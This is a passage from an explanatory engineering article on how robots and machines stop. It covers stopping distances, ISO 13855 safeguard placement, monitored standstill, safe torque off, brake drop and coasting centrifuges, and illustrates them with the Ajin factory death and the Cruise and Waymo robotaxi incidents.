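These times can be very short when the sensor is close to the controller. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports measurements on a UR10e robot arm fitted with a touch-sensitive skin. The median time from detected contact to a full stop was 0.22 seconds, and the arm moved a median of 1.5 centimetres after contact. These medians suggest an average speed of about 7 centimetres per second during the stop, so the arm was probably moving slowly at many of the contacts. The paper discusses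 an arm speed of 40 centimetres per second. From that speed, steady braking over 0.22 seconds would take 4.4 centimetres, even without any delay.

### Published stopping data for robot arms

Most joints of a robot arm rotate, so manufacturers usually publish stopping distances as angles. A joint turning at speed *ω* continues through an angle of *ωt* during the delay *t* and a further *ω*²*J*/(2*τ*) during braking, where *τ* is the braking torque. *J* is the moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the arm and its load resist a change in rotation.

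This formula explains why load, speed and reach all lengthen a stop. A small load of mass *m* at a distance *r* from the joint adds *mr*² to the moment of inertia, so doubling *r* quadruples the load's contribution. The end of a longer arm also travels farther through the same angle.

The table gives figures at full speed, extension and load for the first axis, which swings the whole arm around its base. They come from ABB's *Product specification* for the IRB 760 (2021) and for the IRB 1200 (2021), and Kuka's *KR AGILUS sixx Assembly Instructions* (2013). The last column is the angle multiplied by the arm's reach, which estimates how far the end of the outstretched arm travels.

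| Robot arm and reach | Stop category | Angle | Time | Approximate travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABB IRB 760, 3.2 m | 0 | 32.9° | 0.75 s | 1.8 m |
| ABB IRB 760, 3.2 m | 1 | 54.3° | 1.19 s | 3.0 m |
| ABB IRB 1200-5/0.9, 0.9 m | 0 | 49° | 0.24 s | 0.8 m |
| ABB IRB 1200-5/0.9, 0.9 m | 1 | 70° | 0.41 s | 1.1 m |
| Kuka KR 6 R900 sixx, 0.9 m | 0 | 113.59° | 0.507 s | 1.8 m |

The large ABB arm takes about three times as long to stop as the small one. It turns through smaller angles, but when it is outstretched its end travels much further because its reach is longer. Size class is still a poor guide to stopping, because the small Kuka arm has almost the same reach as the small ABB arm but turns through more than twice the angle after a category 0 stop. Differences in top speed, load and braking may contribute, so a site needs the figures for its exact model.

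On both ABB arms, a controlled stop takes longer and lets the arm travel further than removing power immediately. This order doesn't always hold. ABB's *Product specification* for another arm, the CRB 1300, notes that a category 0 stop is not necessarily the worst case, because the outcome depends on load, speed, application and wear.

Controlled stops are better for the machinery. According to ABB's *Product specification IRB 6760* (2026), emergency stops at high speed or with heavy loads shorten the life of the gearboxes, and the document recommends category 1 whenever the risk assessment permits it. For an arm that behaves like the two in the table, a category 1 stop needs more room.

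The published figures also leave out several things that can lengthen a stop:

- ABB's tests for the two arms in the table moved one axis at a time. Moving several together can lengthen the stop, as both ABB's CRB 1300 specification and a Doosan manual annex, *Stop Distance and Stop Time*, point out.
- The Doosan annex starts the clock when the stop signal is generated. The time that a person, a camera or an agent needs to notice the danger comes on top.
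- A fault can make a stop much longer. For a single failure, Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* adds 500 milliseconds to the stopping time and assumes that each axis travels until it hits its mechanical end stop.

Manufacturers differ on whether stops get longer with age. Yaskawa's *MH24 Operating And Maintenance Manual* warns that brake wear can change the coasting distance and recommends checking it yearly. Omron's *iX4 650 H/HS and 800 H/HS Robot with EtherCAT User's Manual* states that stopping distances and times do not degrade with age or normal use, and change only if part of the mechanism fails. Both statements may be right, because the robots differ in design. An old data sheet is therefore more reliable for some arms than for others, and a site can measure its robot's stops to check whether the published figures still apply.

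### From stopping time to the position of a safeguard

A light curtain protects the technician only if the arm becomes safe before a hand can reach it from the curtain. ISO 13855, the international standard on positioning safeguards, expresses this requirement as a minimum distance between the curtain and the arm. The current third edition appeared on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), and the standard derives from a 1998 European standard.

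The calculation begins with the overall system response time, *T*. ISO defines this as the time from the moment the sensing function is actuated until the intended risk reduction is achieved. The definition doesn't require a complete standstill, because slowing a part down may sometimes be enough. The company Pilz, which makes safety equipment, gives the basic formula in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*:

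*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*S* is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the hazard zone, and it must be at least 100 millimetres. *K* is the person's approach speed, which is 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms and 1,600 for walking. *D*<sub>DS</sub> allows for how far a hand can reach through or past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. *Z* covers other effects, such as measurement uncertainty or weakening brakes.

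*T* consists of the response time of the safety-related devices, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance. An engineer can calculate or measure *T*, and a measured value has to be the highest of ten measurements.

In the example cell, the light curtain stops the arm described above. The delay is 0.2 seconds and braking takes 0.3 seconds, so *T* is 0.5 seconds before any tolerance. At the hand speed of 2,000 millimetres per second, the first term is 1,000 millimetres. When the result exceeds 500 millimetres, the standard allows the designer to use the walking speed instead, provided that the final distance is at least 500 millimetres. The first term is then 800 millimetres, and the designer adds *D*<sub>DS</sub> and *Z*.

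If the stop signal went through the slower software, *T* would be 1.5 seconds and the curtain would have to stand at least 2.4 metres from the hazard zone. Few laboratories have that much space around a bench, which is a practical reason to wire a light curtain directly to the robot's safety circuit.

This formula assumes that the hazard zone stays put. The 2024 edition adds a calculation for hazards that move towards the person, such as a mobile robot. Pilz's version for an unknown direction of approach adds a distance *S*<sub>M</sub>, which can be written as:

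*S*<sub>M</sub> = *v*₀*T* − ½*b t*<sub>b</sub>² + ½*c t*<sub>r</sub>²

Here *v*₀ is the machine's speed at the start, *b* its braking rate and *t*<sub>b</sub> its braking time. The last term allows for acceleration *c* during the control system's response time *t*<sub>r</sub>. For an arm moving at a steady 1.5 metres per second, the stopping distance is 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.525 metres, as before.

Pilz's printed formula seems to underestimate how far a machine travels if it is still speeding up. If the arm accelerated at 2 metres per second squared during the 0.2-second delay, it would reach 1.9 metres per second and travel 0.70 metres in all. The formula gives only 0.55 metres because it leaves out the extra braking distance caused by the higher speed. A designer should take the calculation from the standard itself and check it against the machine's actual motion.

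ISO 13855 also has limits that matter in a laboratory. It does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, or hazards from ejected liquids, heat, fumes or gases. If a standard for that type of machine sets different requirements, those take precedence. If a person can get completely inside the protected space, the designer also has to prevent anyone from resetting or restarting the machine while that person is still there.

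The scope includes two types of vision-based protective device that meet their own technical specifications. It does not list a general-purpose camera that sends images to an AI agent. Such a system would also be hard to fit into the formula because its response time may vary with the model, the network and other work in progress, and ten quick responses in a test would not rule out a much slower one later.

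### Safeguards that adjust to the robot's speed

A fixed distance has to allow for the worst case, so the robot may stop when a person is in no danger. Some systems recalculate the distance as the robot moves. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes software that surrounds a robot's links with virtual spheres, which expand as the robot speeds up and shrink as it slows down. The software recomputes the radius every 0.1 seconds from the speeds of the robot and the person, the reaction time, the stopping time and several margins for error.

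Production took 11% longer with this system than with no safety interventions, and the system was more efficient than a conventional method that slows the robot according to distance. But the interval between updates adds a delay. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that is approaching at 1.5 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 31 centimetres from one update to the next, so the protective distance has to include that movement.

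*An experimental evaluation of robot stopping approaches for improving fluency* tested a similar idea on a Franka robot arm with 27 volunteers, who repeatedly walked into its workspace along assigned paths. Software calculated the arm's stopping time and triggered a stop when necessary. Adjusting the safety zones during operation helped the people and robot work together more smoothly. Both systems depend on an accurate stopping time, so an unexpected load in the gripper could make the calculated zone too small.

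Walking robots don't yet have a standard stopping calculation. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a work cell built so that the emergency stop brings a two-legged robot to a controlled standing halt with the power still on, because a walking robot that lost power would fall. ISO 13855 could be applied to the placement of the protective equipment, but no machinery standard governs how a legged robot stops. The paper tentatively compares the halt to a category 1 stop but leaves the classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops and whether it ever loses power. In the distance formula, *T* would have to include the time the robot takes to regain a stable stance.

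## Holding position with the power on

A robot's motors keep working while it stands still under power. If the arm in the example cell brakes to a standstill and stays powered, holding a 2-kilogram rack of vials 0.7 metres out from a joint, that joint has to supply about 14 newton-metres of torque (2 × 9.81 × 0.7) to keep the rack up, plus more for the weight of the arm.

The arm produces this torque through a control loop, which repeats many times a second:

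1. A sensor measures the angle of the joint.
2. The controller subtracts the measured angle from the target angle to get the error, *e*.
3. The controller calculates a torque that will reduce the error.
4. The drive sends the motor the current that produces this torque.

A common rule for the third step is:

*τ* = *K*<sub>p</sub>*e* + *K*<sub>i</sub>∫*e* d*t* − *K*<sub>d</sub>*ω*

Here *τ* is the torque, *ω* is the speed of the joint, and the three *K* values are settings. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint back to its target. The second grows while any error remains, which lets the arm carry a steady load without sagging. The third damps the movement.

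This rule also makes a holding arm dangerous to someone it has trapped. If a technician pushes against the arm to free a hand, the error grows and the motor pushes back. If the technician keeps pushing, the second term keeps rising until the drive reaches its torque limit.

The loop also depends on its sensor. If the sensor wrongly reports that the joint has moved, the motor will drive a stationary arm out of position to compensate. The same loop carries out ordinary moves, so the arm will leave its position as soon as any program sends a new target.

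### Monitored standstill

An unmonitored hold uses only this loop. A monitored hold adds safe operating stop, a safety function defined in IEC 61800-5-2, the international standard on safety functions in motor drives. According to Schneider Electric's *SOS*, the ordinary controller, which is not safety-related, still holds the machine in place while the drive checks the position. The function therefore limits how far the machine can move before something intervenes, but does not make the hold stronger.

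SEW-Eurodrive's *SOS* describes how the drive triggers safe torque off if the motor moves more than a set amount from its stop position. The motor can then no longer push the arm or hold it up. SEW-Eurodrive's *SS2-t*, which covers a controlled stop followed by a monitored hold, states that something else, such as a mechanical brake, must then keep the machine at rest.

The set amount is smaller than the distance the arm may actually travel. Suppose the limit is one degree on a joint that swings an arm of 0.9 metres horizontally, and a fault accelerates the end of the arm at 5 metres per second squared:

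- The end of the arm moves 1.6 centimetres before it crosses the limit, by which time its speed is 0.4 metres per second.
- If the torque takes 0.05 seconds to disappear, the arm moves another 2.6 centimetres and speeds up to 0.65 metres per second.
- If the brake takes a further 0.1 seconds to engage, the arm coasts for 6.5 centimetres.
- Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes the last 4.2 centimetres.

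The total is about 15 centimetres, roughly nine times the limit. A site needs this total to judge whether a hand is safe beside a monitored arm, and has to get the delays from the drive and brake data or measure them.

Monitoring may also start after a delay. In SEW-Eurodrive's version, it begins only after a set time so that the motor can brake first. Schneider Electric's function has a similar delay. A technician who sees the arm stop early in that interval could reach in before monitoring begins.

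Manufacturers offer safe operating stop largely so that people can work near a machine without shutting it down. Siemens' *SINAMICS S120 Function Manual* allows personnel into protected areas while the function is active. Dold's *Safe Operating Stop (SOS)* recommends it where people often intervene by hand and disconnecting the power supply is impractical, such as during set-up or the first run of a new machining program. Pilz's *Safe operating stop (SOS)* gives tool changes as an example. According to Siemens, the control also stays active, so the machine can resume production without referencing (moving an axis to a known point to find its position again).

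An engineer who needs a monitored hold should ask for the behaviour at standstill, including what monitors it, rather than rely on the category number. Siemens distinguishes safe stop 1, which ends with the motor power off, from safe stop 2, which keeps it on. Universal Robots describes category 2 as keeping the drives powered, but classes its own category 2 stops as either safe stop 1 or safe stop 2.

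### A stop that leaves the joint passive

By contrast, the Stop command in BB, the Beam Bots robotics library, halts an actuator and then leaves it passive, so it no longer actively resists outside forces. This happens whether the programmer chooses an immediate stop, which is the default, or a smooth deceleration. A separate command, Hold, maintains the position.

For a joint that swings horizontally, the difference between Stop and Hold may be hard to see. When a shoulder joint holds up an arm carrying a rack of vials, Stop may let the arm sink onto the bench unless a brake, a counterweight or gear friction supports it. People sometimes want a passive joint, though. If the arm has pinned someone's hand, they may be able to push it away after a Stop, whereas a Hold would resist them.

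If an AI agent has learned from a Doosan arm that "stop" leaves the torque on, it could make a Beam Bots arm drop its load by using a command of the same name. The designer can reduce this risk by naming the agent's tools after the end state, such as "stop and hold" and "stop and release". Hold is still an ordinary software command, so a site that wants to use it to protect people would still need independent monitoring.

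### When holding is safer than cutting power

An emergency stop is normally category 0 or 1. The power may stay on after the stop only if cutting it would create further risks and the standstill is monitored. Safe operating stop is a drive function that can do this monitoring. A category 2 stop without monitoring does not meet the exception.

If the machine moves when it should be holding position, the monitoring removes the power, which is what the designer was trying to avoid. The designer has to judge that a machine moving under a faulty controller is worse than one without power, and then limit the damage from the loss of power, for example with a brake.

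If the motor on a vertical axis loses torque and the brake takes 0.1 seconds to engage, an unsupported load can fall about 5 centimetres. If the brake takes 0.2 seconds, the load can fall about 20 centimetres, and the brake then has to stop it moving at 2 metres per second. The motor can prevent this drop by holding the load until the brake has closed. Once a sound brake is carrying the load, there is usually little reason to keep the motor on.

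An arm with good brakes can lose power without falling. A gripper that closes with a spring, or has a screw mechanism that cannot run backwards, may also keep its grip without power, but an electric gripper that relies on motor torque may loosen and drop a flask of solvent. The designer of the example cell may therefore want to cut power to the arm while keeping the gripper powered, which requires separate circuits.

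Holding position can also be the wrong response when the arm is holding a vessel. If the arm is pouring from a flask when the stop arrives and it holds its position, it will keep pouring until the flask is empty. The safe state is an upright flask, so the arm has to make one more move, and someone has to have checked beforehand that this move is safe with a person nearby.

### Robots that balance

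The emergency-stop exception looks unavoidable for a robot that would fall without power, but monitoring such a robot is harder than monitoring a fixed arm. A standing robot may have to make small corrections at its hips and ankles to keep its balance. If the monitoring allowed each joint only a narrow range of positions, an ordinary correction could trip it and make the robot fall. A designer might instead monitor whether the feet stay in place and the body stays within a set region, but would have to prove that those measurements are reliable enough for a safety function.

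A standing halt also cannot last indefinitely, because the robot's battery keeps draining. A person who bumps into the robot may still knock it over. The procedure therefore needs a next step, such as lowering the robot to a sitting position or attaching it to a support, before anyone works underneath or beside it.

Existing standards do not fully cover these robots. According to the proposal for a new standard, as BSI presents it, ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 on industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover robots in industry. The new document, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1*. By June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation (stage 30.20), so its requirements could still change and no manufacturer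 could yet claim conformity with a published edition.

The draft covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It excludes robots that travel solely under a person's control. It also excludes potentially explosive environments, so a walking robot that carried flammable solvent through an area with vapour could fall outside it even after publication. A planned second part will deal with how integrators fit these robots into a workplace, where most questions about emergency stops and access to a particular site would arise.

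### A waiting machine looks like a stopped one

An arm waiting for a signal looks the same from outside the guard as one that has lost power, but it may start at full speed when the signal arrives.

On 18 June 2016, the assembly line stopped at a car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama, run by Joon LLC under the name Ajin USA. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, and three co-workers entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed Elsea, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2016). She died of her injuries.

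According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, nobody in the cell had followed the lockout procedures that would have cut the energy to the machinery. The company had written the procedures and knew that the law required them. It also knew that for at least two years its supervisors had not enforced them effectively. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in front of their supervisors, and supervisors did so themselves on two other occasions.

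The Justice Department did not identify in its account what triggered the restart. A machine waiting on a sensor fault is especially dangerous because clearing the fault may give the program the signal it needs to continue. An AI agent could also cause such an accident, since it might reasonably infer from the cleared fault in its status data that the job could continue, and send the next move while people were still inside.

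A monitored standstill might have saved her by cutting the torque soon after the robot began to move, if the robot had such a function and it was active. But the cell held several robots and other machines, and each hazardous one would have needed its own monitoring. US law requires employers to have and use procedures for de-energising machinery during servicing and maintenance, so a manufacturer's statement that people may enter during a safe operating stop does not by itself settle whether they may repair something there.

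Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful violation of the lockout standard. In 2020 a federal court sentenced it to a $500,000 fine, the maximum the statute allowed, and $1,000,000 in restitution to Elsea's estate. The court also imposed three years' probation, with weekly inspections and an outside auditor.

The workplace-safety citations were a separate matter and took longer to resolve. EHS Today reported that the penalties first proposed in 2016 totaled $2,565,621 across Ajin and two staffing agencies. According to the U.S. Department of Labor (2023), Ajin contested its citations, but a judge upheld most of them in February 2023 and the company had to pay more than $1.3 million. The department listed 51 violations in its 2023 announcement and 23 in its 2016 announcement.

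### "Stay where you are" on a public road

For a machine that has just hit someone, staying put seems the obvious safe state. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped after such a collision in San Francisco and then moved again. A human driver in the next lane had struck a pedestrian and thrown her into the car's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from an investigation report that Cruise commissioned. The times run from the car's first contact with her:

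- 0 seconds: the car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 miles per hour (30 kilometres per hour), and its software misclassifies the collision as a side impact.
- 1.78 seconds: the car comes to rest with her underneath.
- 1.83 seconds: the car accelerates again to pull over.
- Within 5 seconds: remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving.
- 5.8 seconds: wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode that gradually slows the car.
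- 8.8 seconds: the car comes to rest for good.

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Before that, it had been stationary for a twentieth of a second, too short a time for anyone to assess the scene or intervene. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an override from remote staff before it moved again.

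The second movement was a safety measure, intended to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the name does not guarantee minimal risk. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that its cars would pull out of traffic after many collisions and stay still after others, depending on how the software classified the impact. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it was the worst available choice with a person under the car.

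Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that an updated car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company has since stopped operating. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

In its early communication with some regulators, Cruise disclosed the stop but not the dragging, according to Fortune (2024), and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. Many robots have recovery routines that lift the arm or return it to its home position after a fault, and such a routine can drag whatever the arm has caught. A laboratory log that records only the first standstill could miss this dragging.

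In December 2025, driverless cars in San Francisco caused trouble by staying where they had stopped. A power cut on 20 December affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and darkened traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's cars stopped in front of intersections and others in the middle of them.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first request confirmation from remote staff that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but so many requested confirmation that a backlog built up. Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution when one car needs it, but a power cut causes hundreds of cars to request it at the same time.

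Even a slight overload can create long waits. If 12 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 10, 60 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to ask for help will stand still for six minutes. A laboratory has the same problem if its robots all hold position and call the same technician after a network fault.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so dividing it by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, roughly an hour after the requests began to far exceed their usual volume.

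*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire, although the first unit had already arrived. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. The city documented at least four cases in which first responders had moved Waymo's cars, while Waymo knew of two. The city cautions that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

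Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could block responders after an earthquake or a fire. A halted car that blocks an ambulance is safe only in the narrow sense that its own passengers are safe.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need to request confirmation less often. These changes should shorten the queue of requests in another power cut, but a car may still halt for an unanticipated reason, and then someone has to move it. SFCTA reports that Waymo and San Francisco officials agreed at a city hearing that first responders have to do this too often.

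## Removing power from the actuators

A motor without power can't push anything, even if its controller is faulty or an AI agent keeps sending move commands. But it also can't brake or hold up a load, so momentum and gravity determine what the machine does next.

### Contactors, safe torque off and dump valves

A contactor is a large switch that an electromagnet holds closed. Pressing the emergency stop cuts the current to the electromagnet, and a spring opens the switch. If the contactor sits between the mains and the drive, the drive's capacitors still hold some charge after it opens. A 1,000-microfarad capacitor at 565 volts, the peak voltage of a 400-volt supply, stores 160 joules (½*CV*²). This energy could run a 500-watt motor for up to a third of a second.

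Safe torque off works inside the drive by blocking the transistors that feed current to the motor. Kollmorgen's *STO (Safe Torque Off)* describes a function with two inputs, where the motor loses power within 10 milliseconds if either loses its signal. A broken wire therefore has the same effect as pressing the stop button. Schneider Electric points out that a drive with this function needs no external contactors for a category 0 stop, which saves money and shortens the response. However, the company describes the function's purpose as preventing an unintended start, not stopping a motor.

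The motor can still move if the transistors short-circuit. According to Schneider Electric, a motor with four pairs of magnetic poles can then turn by up to 45°. A turn of 45° moves the load 1.25 millimetres if the motor drives a screw that advances 10 millimetres per turn, but it swings the end of a half-metre arm mounted directly on the shaft about 39 centimetres.

Machines that run on compressed air have a dump valve, which shuts off the supply and vents the air downstream. Most cylinders then lose their force, but a one-way valve can trap air in some of them. At 6 bar, a cylinder with a 50-millimetre bore pushes with about 1,200 newtons, roughly the weight of 120 kilograms, and trapped air can maintain that force after the dump valve opens.

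A category 1 stop combines braking with one of these methods. Schneider Electric's *Application Examples STO* describes a version built around a safety relay:

1. The relay tells the drive to stop immediately.
2. The drive brakes the motor.
3. After a set delay, the relay triggers safe torque off.

The relay in this version measures time, not speed. If the drive doesn't respond to the request and the delay is 0.5 seconds, an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres under power before it starts to coast. Some drives avoid this by monitoring the deceleration and removing torque early if the motor isn't slowing down.

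The circuit in Kollmorgen's *Wiring Example Emergency Stop with Stop Category 1* (2014) also disconnects the mains supply after the delay, but the drive's 24-volt control supply must stay on. A controlled stop therefore needs some electricity, and a power cut can make it uncontrolled.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Contactor ahead of the drive | The drive's mains supply | Spinning parts, raised loads, charged capacitors, air pressure, heat; live terminals on the supply side |
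| Safe torque off | The motor's torque | Spinning parts, raised loads, air pressure, heat; mains voltage in the drive and fully charged capacitors |
| Dump valve | Air pressure downstream of the valve | Electric motors under power; trapped air; pressure upstream; loads that the air was holding up |
| Category 1 with a timed relay | Most of the motion, then the torque or the mains supply | Raised loads, air pressure and heat; electricity as in the first or second row |

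The drive's settings also affect what it takes to restore torque. By default, after a stop on a running axis, Kollmorgen's drive requires someone to disable the axis, release safe torque off, clear a fault and enable the axis again. With the alternative setting, they only have to release safe torque off. An agent's program that has kept sending target positions could then move the axis immediately, unless another part of the safety circuit requires a deliberate start. Kollmorgen specifies the default setting where a switch triggers safe torque off.

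### A vertical axis falls before its brake closes

A spring usually closes a motor's holding brake, and a magnetic coil keeps it open while the machine runs. When the coil loses power, its magnetic field has to fade and the spring has to move before the brake grips.

Suppose a vertical axis loses torque and its brake takes 0.15 seconds to engage. Ignoring friction, the load falls:

*h* = ½*gt*² = ½ × 9.81 × 0.15² ≈ 0.11 metres

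By then it is moving at about 1.5 metres per second, and the brake still has to stop it. Kollmorgen's *Safety*, a paper on vertical axes, recommends a brake with 30% more torque than the maximum load needs. Only the surplus slows a falling load, because the rest of the torque merely balances its weight. If the surplus is a fraction *s* of the load, the braking distance is *h*/*s*:

- With a 30% surplus, the load falls another 0.37 metres, or 0.48 metres in all.
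- With a 100% surplus, it falls another 0.11 metres, or 0.22 metres in all.

A load already descending at 0.5 metres per second would travel about 0.85 metres with the weaker brake. Friction and the inertia of the motor and gears shorten these distances on a real axis, but a designer who counts only the drop before the brake closes can still badly underestimate the total distance.

A controlled stop avoids most of this drop. In Kollmorgen's *AKD Controlled Stop With Brake*, the motor slows the load, and the drive then stays enabled long enough for the brake to engage. Kollmorgen's *AKD2G Controlled Stop and Holding Brake Timing* warns that safe torque off skips this sequence. The brake may then close while the motor is still turning, which damages the brake.

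Repeated emergency stops can also wear out a brake designed only for holding, according to Kollmorgen's *Wiring Example Emergency Stop with Stop Category 0*. Oil, glazed friction pads and broken springs weaken brakes too. The springs rarely all break at once, so the holding force tends to decline gradually, and regular tests can catch the decline.

*Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), from Germany's statutory accident insurance body, DGUV, gives detailed advice on brake tests. Where people reach under an axis only briefly, the control system should test the brake automatically at least every eight hours or once a shift. Where people regularly work underneath, a second, independent device should be able to hold the load. During maintenance, someone should prop the axis up or lower it to its end position if possible. An AI agent that runs such an axis overnight needs to schedule time for the brake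 test.

In the test, the motor pushes against a brake that is already closed, so a brake can pass and still take longer than before to stop a moving load. DGUV therefore prefers a category 1 stop for protective stops, in which the motor does the braking and the brake only has to hold the load.

### A centrifuge coasts for minutes

Gravity has little effect on a laboratory centrifuge, but its rotor stores a lot of energy. If a constant torque *T* slows a rotor with moment of inertia *J* from an angular speed *ω*, it stops after:

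*t* = *Jω*/*T*

A benchtop rotor might have a moment of inertia of 0.05 kilogram metres squared and turn at 4,000 revolutions per minute, or 419 radians per second. With the power off, friction and air resistance might supply 0.05 newton-metres:

*t* = 0.05 × 419 / 0.05 = 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes

If the motor adds 1 newton-metre of braking torque, the rotor stops in about 20 seconds. Air resistance falls as the rotor slows, so a real rotor may coast longer than the formula predicts.

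Schneider Electric advises placing a guard far enough from dangerous parts that an operator can reach them only after they stop coasting. That works for a part that coasts for half a second. The centrifuge rotor coasts for seven minutes, so for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the guard would have to be 670 metres away. The centrifuge therefore needs a lid that stays locked, even without power, until the rotor has stopped.

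A category 1 stop seems clearly better here, but if it is purely timed, a faulty drive could accelerate the rotor until the relay removes the torque. If the relay allows 25 seconds for braking and the drive accelerates the rotor with the same 1 newton-metre of torque, the rotor would reach about 8,500 revolutions per minute, more than twice its original speed and possibly more than it can withstand. Monitoring the deceleration matters much more for a heavy rotor than for a small arm that stops within half a second.

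Braking also has to remove this rotor's stored energy, about 4,400 joules, and a drive often does so by turning it into heat in a resistor. The resistor may be hot enough to burn someone who opens the cabinet soon after a stop.

### When cutting power makes things worse

There are good reasons to treat cutting power as the default. It needs no working software, and it usually fails in the right direction when a wire breaks. The view that it is always the safest choice goes too far, because some machines use power to control a hazard:

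- An axis without a sound brake drops its load when the motor loses torque.
- A lathe whose clamp needs hydraulic pressure may release a spinning workpiece. A piece 0.1 metres from the centre at 1,500 revolutions per minute leaves at about 16 metres per second.
- A chemical reactor may overheat when its cooling pump stops.

DGUV advises that if the control system detects a brake fault while people can reach the axis, the axis should move immediately to a safe position, as far as it still can. This move needs the motor, so someone who saw the warning and cut the power would leave the load hanging on the brake that had just failed its test.

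Engineers can prevent many of these problems with reliable brakes and spring-closed clamps. A backup supply can power a controlled stop or a cooling pump. Braking an arm for half a second at 1 kilowatt takes only 500 joules, about three times the energy in the capacitor described above. Running a 1-kilowatt cooling pump for an hour takes 3.6 million joules, which requires a large battery.

These remedies also leave more energy in the machine. A spring-closed clamp can still crush a finger, and a battery keeps its terminals live after someone opens the main switch. The designer of the example cell might cut power to the arm and keep the cooling running on a backup supply, but a technician who later repairs the pump needs to know about that supply.

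### One red button, two possible stops

On some robots, the installer can set the emergency-stop input to trigger either a category 0 or a category 1 stop, according to ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020). The emergency stop defaults to category 0, unless the manual for the particular robot arm states otherwise, and protective stops default to category 1. With these defaults, pressing the emergency stop cuts power immediately, while opening a gate that triggers a protective stop makes the arm brake before power is cut.

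According to Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function*, the emergency stop on its robots can trigger either safe torque off or safe stop 1, in which the arm brakes before losing torque. Safe stop 1 is the default. A protective stop has a third option, safe stop 2, which leaves the power on.

| Robot controller | Emergency stop: choices | Emergency stop: default | Protective stop: choices |
|---|---|---|---|
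| ABB | Category 0 or 1 | Category 0, with exceptions for some arms | Category 0 or 1 |
| Doosan Robotics | Safe torque off or safe stop 1 | Safe stop 1 | Safe torque off, safe stop 1 or safe stop 2 |

Two identical red buttons in the same laboratory can therefore produce different stops, and a technician who knows the default setting still can't be sure the installer kept it. In the earlier table of stopping distances, the big ABB arm travels about 1.2 metres further in a category 1 stop than in a category 0 stop.

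A high safety rating doesn't show that the installer configured the right stop either. Doosan Robotics gives its emergency-stop function a dangerous failure rate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one failure in 4,000 years of continuous operation. That figure covers only failures to carry out whichever stop was configured.

The settings can also change how the robot restarts. If Doosan's Nudge function is on and the end of the arm is inside its collaborative zone, a person can restart the robot after a protective stop by pushing the arm. This is convenient for someone who works beside the robot all day, but a visitor who bumps into the arm might restart it by accident.

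### Emergency stop, emergency switching off and isolation

An emergency stop may leave the electricity on. Emergency switching off protects against electric shock, but it can leave an arm raised, a rotor spinning or air under pressure. Isolation is the only one of the three that covers every energy source.

Manuals sometimes confuse an emergency stop with emergency switching off. One drive manual, *Safety Function STO*, explains that safe torque off can provide an emergency stop because the mains voltage may stay on, but states in the next line that an emergency stop requires a contactor that disconnects the mains. The second line probably refers to emergency switching off, and the contradiction may come from a translation. An electrician who relied on the first line alone could open a drive that was still live. The *S300 Product Safety Guide* warns of electric shock because safe torque off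 does not electrically separate the power output.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates isolation under *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, 29 CFR 1910.147. The standard defines an energy-isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy, such as a disconnect switch, a line valve or a block. It excludes "push buttons, selector switches and other control circuit type devices". J. J. Keller's *Power buttons not energy isolating devices* applies this exclusion to power switches and emergency-stop buttons.

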